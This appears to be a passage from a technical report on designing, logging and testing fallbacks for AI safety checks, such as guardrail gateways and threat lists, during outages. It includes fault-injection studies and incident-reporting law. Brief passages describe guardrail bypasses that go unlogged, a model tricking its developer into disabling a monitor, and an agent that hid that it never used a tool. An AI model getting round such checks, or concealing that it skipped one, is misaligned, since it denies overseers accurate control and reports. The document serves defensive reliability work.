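During the Gemini outage, customers who paid per request mostly received error 429, "Resource Exhausted". This code normally means the customer has used up a limit, so a developer could have spent the two hours looking for a fault in their own traffic.

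API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the documentation for AISIX, a gateway that screens traffic to and from AI models, describes a clearer message. On some routes, when a check could not run and the gateway blocks the reply, it returns the error code "guardrail_unavailable" and text saying that a guardrail could not evaluate the response. The user learns that something failed and is not accused of violating a rule.

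A detailed message also helps attackers, who would learn from "The threat list is down" that malicious links are more likely than usual to get through. For the invented service, a message such as "Sending links is temporarily unavailable; your request has not broken any rule" is enough for harmless users. If the assistant is still sending some links based on the static check's verdict, it is probably better not to announce that publicly until the outage is over.

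The notice must also come from a system that still works. Cloudflare's November 2025 outage locked many customers out of their settings. An operator should host its status page and manual switch separately from the service they report on and control.

### Recording which mode produced each verdict

After the outage, the operator needs to find every request that the static check handled. A log that records only "allowed" or "blocked" doesn't show which requests those were. The outage's start and end times are not enough either, because a circuit breaker may have switched some machines to the static check earlier than others.

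Each record should therefore include the mode (full check, static check, person, or no check), the reason for the switch, the version of the static rules, and the age of any stored threat list. The operator can then also calculate separate error rates for the full and static checks. Otherwise, an outage would make the full check look worse than it is.

An empty log field is a poor way to record that nothing went wrong, because it can also mean that no check ran. The AISIX gateway, for example, runs no guardrails on the Files routes that applications use to upload and download files, even if the operator has attached a guardrail and set it to fail closed. The usage log doesn't mark the check as missing, and its guardrail evidence fields are empty. API7 warns operators that an empty section on these routes does not confirm coverage.

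AISIX records many failures well. If a check fails and the operator has chosen to fail open, the log gives the cause, such as a timeout at a particular vendor. A separate label on its performance data distinguishes blocks caused by an outage from those caused by a policy match. But the log field for bypasses keeps only the first one in each request. An operator can also let the gateway release long streamed replies without fully inspecting them, and it does not log these as bypasses.

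A guardrail can also be switched on without applying to anything. In AISIX, an operator attaches each guardrail to a model, a user's key or another scope. If someone deletes the last attachment, the guardrail stops checking traffic. The gateway treats this as a valid setting and logs a warning once, which an operator could easily miss.

A safer design gives every request a record and treats a missing mode as a fault. The same log comparison that could have exposed Claude Code's Monitor fault would then also reveal an unscreened route, such as a file route with 5,000 requests and no verdicts.

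### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Recovering from an outage can cause another one. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google's full report as republished by its customer Ventrata, traces Google Cloud's June 2025 failure to Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within its quota.

On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks. It released the code region by region, but no policy in use at the time triggered it, so the gradual release never tested it. The code had no proper error handling. On 12 June, at about 10:45 am Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered Google's databases, which copied it around the world within seconds. In a shorter report, Google (2025) attributes the policy to an automated quota update. Service Control then crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

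Engineers started working on the problem within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. They had built a "red button" for switching off the new quota check, and it was ready to roll out about 25 minutes into the incident. The rollout finished within 40 minutes, and smaller regions began to recover first.

In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database holding their policies. Service Control lacked the usual random, increasing delay between attempts. Engineers had to limit the rate of restarts and move some traffic to other databases. According to Google, the outage ended at 1:49 pm in us-central1 and at 12:48 pm in all other regions. Some products then took up to another hour to clear their backlogs, and some took longer.

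Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers also lost their own monitoring, which ran on Google Cloud. GitLab's *Incident Review*, a customer's log of the day, records attempts to reach Google's support before Google acknowledged the problem on its status page.

After the recovery, Google froze all changes to Service Control and stopped staff from entering policies by hand. It also promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that the system could still serve requests if one check failed.

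That promise makes sense for quotas, since a customer who briefly exceeds a limit does little damage. But Service Control also checks authorisation, and letting everyone through that check could expose customers' data. The report's wording does not distinguish the two checks, but an AI operator that copies the idea should treat them separately.

The surge on restart applies more directly to safety checks. If the example service's 40 machines all reload the threat list as soon as it is available again, they could overload it and take it down again. Giving each machine a random delay of up to several minutes would spread the load, and the static check can keep running in the meantime.

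### A gradual return

Google Cloud restored service slowly after the October 2026 power failure. Power returned to the data halls at 8:20 am, but many storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed to recover. Engineers held back services that would have added to the load. They began readmitting traffic in steps at 11:45, and the cloud services were fully available again at 12:11, apart from some virtual machines.

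The invented service could return to normal in a similar way. The program first checks that the threat list correctly answers queries whose answers are already known. It then sends 1% of live requests to the full check, then 10%, 50% and 100%, pausing at each step. If errors or delays rise, it goes back a step. The static check handles the remaining requests, as well as any sent to the full check that get no verdict in time.

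A trial on a small share of traffic makes slow replies and error codes easy to spot, but not missing data. At 10% of traffic, the list should add only about one catch every 11 minutes, so an empty list could go unnoticed through a half-hour trial.

Requests from the outage make a better test because no user is waiting for the result. A ten-minute outage leaves 60,000 of them, which should produce about nine such catches if the list is healthy. Finding none would be strong evidence of missing data.

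The operator can also use these stored requests to test the list under load. While live traffic is still on the static check, the program can raise the rate of stored requests step by step towards the full check's limit of 120 a second. Each extra minute in static mode adds 6,000 live verdicts to the backlog, so a minute or two at the top rate is probably enough.

Staff should restore the functions they withdrew during the incident one at a time, with payments last. They also have to remove any temporary bypasses and return thresholds to normal. A forgotten bypass could leave the service less safe than it was during the outage, without triggering an alarm.

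### Checking the static verdicts again

*Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* also calls for structured reconciliation after downtime, in which staff make the records from the outage consistent with the main system. According to the study, manual workarounds add errors while the electronic checks that would catch them are unavailable. The equivalent for an AI service is to run the full check on everything the static check decided.

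The full check can handle 20 requests a second on top of live traffic, so rechecking 60,000 verdicts takes 50 minutes. Clearing 60,000 held requests would take the same time. Live requests should always go first, because otherwise the recheck could cause a new outage.

The static check blocked about 1,850 requests, nearly all of them harmless. Rechecking these first with the full check lets the operator tell most of the wrongly blocked users to try again, and it delays the rest of the queue by only a minute and a half.

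Requests that contain links should come next. If they make up 30% of traffic and three quarters of the static check's misses, as in the earlier test cases, rechecking all 18,000 of them takes 15 minutes and covers about 9 of the 12 harmful requests that passed. Covering as many by rechecking the queue in order of arrival would take about 37 minutes.

This review should use the newest threat list available, unlike a test of the check's accuracy. The aim is to find harm, so an address that someone reported after the outage is useful evidence.

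The recheck will also produce false alarms. If the full check catches 80% of the harmful requests that passed, as in the earlier example, it finds about 10 of the 12. At its usual false-block rate, it also flags up to about 290 harmless requests. A reviewer who spends a minute on each flagged request would need about five hours. Cancelling all 300 actions automatically would be unwise, since about 29 in 30 are harmless.

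By then, some of the harm may be impossible to reverse. The operator can still remove a message from company inboxes, warn the people who received it and reset any passwords they may have typed into a false page. But once a payment's 30-second cancellation window has closed, the only options left may be to call the bank and the customer. Functions whose effects are this hard to reverse are the ones to withdraw early.

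### When the law requires a report

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if it results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and infrastructure disruption. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so providers should check the current wording.

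Under this definition, losing a safety check for ten minutes does not appear to be reportable in itself, but it could become reportable if serious harm follows. The definition includes harm that a malfunction causes indirectly, and it is unclear how indirect the harm can be. If the static check passes a link and a thief later uses a password stolen through it to shut down a hospital, lawyers could argue about whether the missing threat list led to the shutdown.

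The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models adds reporting commitments for signatories whose models pose systemic risks. It gives them five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, so they might have less time to report an attack that disabled a safeguard than an accidental fault that led to the same harm.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The incidents it lists require actual harm, with one exception, which is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An expired access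 key would not fit that description, but a model that tricked its developer into switching off a monitor might.

These distinctions depend on why the check stopped and what passed while it was down. A provider may first learn of a serious incident during the recheck, in which case the EU deadline could start that day. It therefore helps to record when each reviewer confirmed a harmful case, as well as when the outage began.

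## Testing the fallback before it is needed

A test can find an expired key or an outdated rule while the full check is still protecting users. The most realistic tests can reveal faults that no laboratory test would, but they can also harm users. An operator can limit that harm by running the safer tests first:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | What protects live users |
|---|---|---|---|
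| Unit tests of the error handling | A timeout that the program treats as "no match" | Expired keys, too little capacity | The code runs on a developer's machine |
| Injected faults in a test system | A slow switch, retry storms, missing log entries | Differences between the test system and the live one | The test system sends no real mail or payments |
| The full safety evaluation with tools switched off | Which harms the fallback misses | Whether alerts reach the right people | The cases are saved, and nothing acts on the verdicts |
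| Injected faults on a small share of live traffic | Live keys that have expired, requests in an unexpected format | Behaviour under full load, rare misses | Few requests take part, and the test stops automatically |
| Exercises with staff | Missed alerts, unclear authority, manual switches that don't work | Faults that nobody thought to stage | A leader can stop the exercise at any time |

### Error handling that nobody has run

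In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. They picked the failures at random from the developers' bug trackers. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost their normal access or their data.

In 44 of those 48 (92%), the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it badly. Among the other failures, the share was only 25%. The developers had foreseen nearly all of these errors, but the code they wrote to deal with them was wrong:

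- In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored the error or only logged it.
- In 8%, it shut down the whole system because it treated a minor error like a fatal one.
- In 2%, it still contained a developer's note to finish it later.
- In another 23%, the mistake was less obvious, but any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed it.

Simple tests or code reviews could have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. With only 48 cases, that figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and 21 of the cases came from a single system, HBase. Bug trackers also contain few of the configuration mistakes that caused several of the outages described earlier.

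Applying this to AI safety checks is an inference, but a fallback is error-handling code and is as easy to leave untested as any other. In the invented service, code that only logs a timeout could report a failed lookup as "no match".

A unit test, which runs one small piece of code by itself, can catch this. The operator gives the program an invented reply for each kind of fault and checks the result. A refused key, for example, should produce "lookup error" and start the static check. Yuan and colleagues suggest starting from each piece of error-handling code and working out what would trigger it, because faults injected at random may never reach the code that runs least often. A unit test could reproduce 77% of the failures they studied, and 98% needed no more than three machines, so a small test system can reveal many failures.

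### Injecting faults into a test system

Waiting for a real outage is a poor way to test a fallback. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study that way. Testers usually put a small program between an agent and the services it calls instead, and have it change, delay or withhold the replies.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues built such a program for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools (*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, 2026). The program can change a reply's content slightly or substantially, return an error message or the wrong type of data, delay the reply by 30 seconds, or never reply. A fault can occur once, come and go, or last for the rest of the run.

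A model classified 57,240 discussions from public MCP software projects to provide a realistic mix of faults. Of these faults, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed content, and 10% were delays or missing replies. About 91% of all the faults were permanent. People probably report a fault less often if it soon disappears, so the mix is better for a stress test than for predicting how often each fault will occur.

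The experiment had 1,350 runs, covering 25 tasks, three agent frameworks and two of OpenAI's open-weight models. Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, yet 420 of the 450 runs with faults still finished. An operator who counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger share of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter model.

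In 55 of those 450 runs, no fault took effect, in most cases because the agent never called a tool. Leaving these runs out increased the average drop in score from 60% to 67%. A test needs to record whether its fault took effect, because otherwise a run without a fault can look like a successful recovery. For example, Strands Agents' *Recovery Strategy Evaluator* documents a grader for agents tested with injected faults. The grader gives a run in which no tool failed a score of 0.5, the lowest passing score.

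AgentChaos, an open-source testing program, changes the replies an agent gets from its model instead of those from its tools. In a safety system, this would test what happens when the safety model itself fails. According to its documentation, AgentChaos intercepts the web traffic between an agent and the model's provider, so testers don't have to change the agent's code. It can return errors, empty replies, garbled text or replies cut off after 30% of their length.

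AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* lists four schedules for these faults: one call fails, every call fails, each call has a 30% chance of failing, or the first three calls fail and the rest succeed. The last two would be useful for testing a circuit breaker. A 30% failure rate should open a breaker with a 10% threshold but not one with a 50% threshold, and three failed calls should not keep a busy service on its fallback for long.

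With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the faults lowered the share of coding problems solved on the HumanEval benchmark by an average of 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the agent system. Cut-off replies did the most damage, and methods for diagnosing faults identified them only 4.3% of the time. A cut-off reply could easily make a safety check give the wrong result. For example, if the safety model answers "Allow only after the user confirms" but the reply breaks off after "Allow", the program receives an unconditional approval.

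AgentChaos concludes on its project page that agent systems ranked the same with all four models tested, but its figures contradict this. EvoMAC lost the least performance with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with GPT-5.2. MapCoder, which passes work through a fixed sequence of agents, did come last with every model. It therefore seems sensible to repeat fault tests whenever the safety model changes.

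The test traffic should include harmful requests whose correct verdict the operator already knows, because a log may not show that a check has stopped working. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of fault into five agent systems and asked models to identify each fault from the logs. One type forced a guardrail to pass a request it should have blocked, which left an ordinary "pass" in the log. The best model named the right type of fault in only 24.8% of cases overall, and the models could almost never identify bypassed guardrails, even with the log of a healthy run for comparison. An operator who sent a known phishing request and checked that it was blocked would detect the bypass immediately.

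### Scoring an honest failure

Iannillo and colleagues had a model grade each run and found that its scoring rubric did not distinguish an agent that reports it cannot use a tool from one that simply fails to use its tools. One agent reported that it could not use a map search tool and offered to try another approach, and it received 0 on every measure. In another run, an agent converted units from memory instead of calling a tool and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Iannillo and colleagues warn that a user would see a plausible answer with no sign that the agent had never consulted the tool.

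The same rubric would be harmful in a safety check, because an operator choosing between two safety models might reject the one that reports a failed lookup and keep the one that guesses. A test should therefore score separately whether the verdict was right, whether the check accurately reported which evidence was missing, and whether the program switched to the correct mode. After a failed lookup, for example, a report that the address is not on the threat list is inaccurate even if the address turns out to be harmless.

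Strands Agents separates its scores in a similar way, with one evaluator for what an agent does after a fault, another for how it explains the fault, and a third for how much of the task it completes. The first gives high marks for trying varied approaches, which may suit a travel assistant, but a safety check with a half-second limit should usually stop trying and switch to its fallback.

### The full safety evaluation without tools

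The saved cases used to measure the static check can also test the switch to it, but the result may depend on how the operator disables the tools. Removing them in the settings may also remove any mention of them from the safety model's prompt, whereas in a real outage the model might still receive their descriptions and try to call them.

It is therefore better to cut the connection to the tools and let the program switch to the static check on its own. If it never switches, the evaluation stalls or returns errors, and the operator learns that the fallback failed. The earlier set of 11,000 saved cases would take less than two minutes at 100 requests a second, so the operator could run it after every change to the rules, the prompt or the model.

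### Faults on live traffic

Only the live service has the real keys, settings and traffic. Deliberately causing failures there is called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice to Netflix's "Simian Army", a set of programs that included Chaos Monkey, which shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. Netflix later developed experiments that send a small share of users to a copy of a service with an injected fault and an equal share to a healthy copy. Each experiment stops automatically if users in the first group have noticeably more trouble starting videos.

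A similar test of the invented service could cut off the threat list for 1% of requests for an hour. At the rates given earlier, each test would add about 90 false blocks, and every two tests would add about one miss. The operator can reduce the harm further by leaving payments and other actions that are hard to reverse out of the test.

The program can avoid nearly all of the harm by running both paths on each request, as in the earlier design with a provisional static verdict, and enforcing only the healthy path's verdict. This reveals expired keys and unreadable requests without affecting users. It doesn't show whether the program enforces the static check's blocks, so a short test with real enforcement is still worthwhile.

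Before the test starts, the operator should set the rule for stopping it. At 1% of traffic, the static check should block about nine requests in five minutes. If the test stops after more than 20 blocks in five minutes, a healthy check would trigger the rule by chance less than once in 100 hours. Any request without a verdict should also stop the test. The fault should expire by itself after a fixed time, in case the system that removes it fails.

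An hour-long test at this scale includes only three or four harmful requests, too few to estimate the miss rate with any precision. It also doesn't show whether the static check can handle all the traffic.

Staff need to be able to tell an injected fault from a real one. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks each injected fault in the log with its type and an identifier. The safety model should not receive this mark, since information about the test might change its behavior.

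### Exercises with staff

Since 2006, Google has run exercises called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing). Teams respond to staged disasters, and some tests disable real systems. An AI operator could run a smaller test by disconnecting the threat list and watching who receives the alert, who decides to renew static mode and how long it takes.

An announced exercise suits a new procedure, because people can ask questions and correct the instructions as they go. But if everyone is waiting for the alert, the exercise doesn't test whether anyone would notice it at three in the morning. An unannounced exercise can test this, but staff who believe the outage is real might take drastic steps, such as shutting down a healthy service or telling customers about a breach. So at least one person who knows about the exercise should follow every decision and be able to end the exercise with an agreed phrase.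 The exercise should also end if a real incident begins.

Exercises are also a good way to test manual controls. During Google Cloud's October 2026 power failure, a controller rejected staff's command to transfer the load. A drill might have revealed this problem earlier, but only if it had reproduced the misleading voltage reading. In the equivalent drill for the invented service, the threat list returns empty replies with a success code, and an engineer is then asked to force the switch to static mode.

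### A written test case

Testers should write down what counts as a pass before they inject the fault. *The Intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026) gives an example for a conversational agent connected to a bank. The tester delays calls to the bank by five seconds while sending many requests at once. The test fails if the user receives a timeout message and the bank has not processed the transaction.

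A test case for the invented service, run in a test system at 100 requests a second, could look like this:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Fault | For ten minutes, the threat list accepts connections but never replies |
| Expected mode | The static check judges every request from the start; the program holds mail with links within 125 seconds |
| Time limit | Every request has a verdict within 0.6 seconds, and no more than 200 are in progress at once |
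| Permitted misses | At most 210 of 1,000 saved harmful requests, and at most 30 of the 400 that involve payments |
| Required log entry | Each request has the mode "static", the reason "threat list timeout", the version of the rules and the age of any stored list |
| Failback | Known-answer queries succeed before any request returns to the full check; traffic then returns in steps of 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%, and the full check re-examines every static verdict |

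The limit of 125 seconds allows for two failed test queries a minute apart. The limits on misses are only slightly above the static check's misses when the operator first measured it, which were 200 overall and 25 for payments. Because the test uses the same requests each time, the results should hardly change unless someone has altered the rules, the prompt or the model. Without the separate limit for payments, payment misses could rise from 25 to 35 without exceeding the overall limit.

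Two variations are worth running. In the first, the threat list returns "no match" to everything, so the program must rely on its known-answer queries to detect the failure. The test allows for extra misses during the first two minutes. In the second, the static check is also broken, and the program should stop everything except page summaries.

### How many clean trials are enough

A fallback that works in every test can still have a high failure rate if there were only a few tests. If it fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the trials cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

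*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

To claim with 95% confidence that the fallback fails less than 1% of the time, the operator needs 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If one trial fails, the operator needs 473 trials in total to make the same claim.

Twelve clean monthly tests rule out only failure rates above about 22%. The earlier estimate of 12.5% for the same record is lower because it averages the chance of failure over the whole month, and is not the chance just before a test. At one test a month, 299 trials would take almost 25 years, and the software would have changed many times by then. Automatic nightly tests would reach 299 in about ten months.

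The trials must also be independent. A ten-minute test with 60,000 requests is close to a single trial of the switch, because all the requests would fail together if the key had expired. Similarly, the log from the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues contains 1,905 injected faults from only 395 runs, because a permanent fault recurred each time the agent called a tool. Only nine of the 1,905 were temporary or intermittent. Even if those nine had been independent and an agent had handled them all perfectly, its failure rate on such faults could still have been as high as 28%.

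Success with one type of fault is also weak evidence of success with another. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations ten times on each of 12 faults. They passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.8 when it returned poor data. An operator who wants to claim a failure rate below 1% for each of the eight faults in the earlier table would need 299 trials of each without a failure, or 2,392 in total. That many trials is feasible for automated tests but not for exercises with staff, so any claim about how reliably people respond will be much weaker.

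### How often to test

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their plans for continuing and recovering computer services at least once a year, and again after substantial changes to systems that support critical or important functions. All but the smallest firms must include switching to backup systems in these tests. Some firms must also undergo simulated attacks at least every three years.

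DORA doesn't mention AI safety checks, but it could plausibly cover one that a bank depends on to approve payments. A yearly test would be a weak standard for the hypothetical service, because its static check would then fail in about one in five outages.

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends testing AI agents much more often, with faults injected at least monthly and staff exercises every quarter. It recommends blocking a new release that fails these tests. AWS sells a fault-injection service, so it has an interest in frequent testing, and it gives no data to support choosing monthly tests over weekly or quarterly ones. It tells operators to inject faults outside the live system, which avoids harm to users but would miss an expired key in the live system.

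No source reviewed here reports how often any developer of frontier models tests the fallback for its own safety checks. A reasonable schedule for the invented service would be to run unit tests and the full evaluation without tools at every release, inject faults into the test system every night, run a short live test each month, and hold a staff exercise each quarter.
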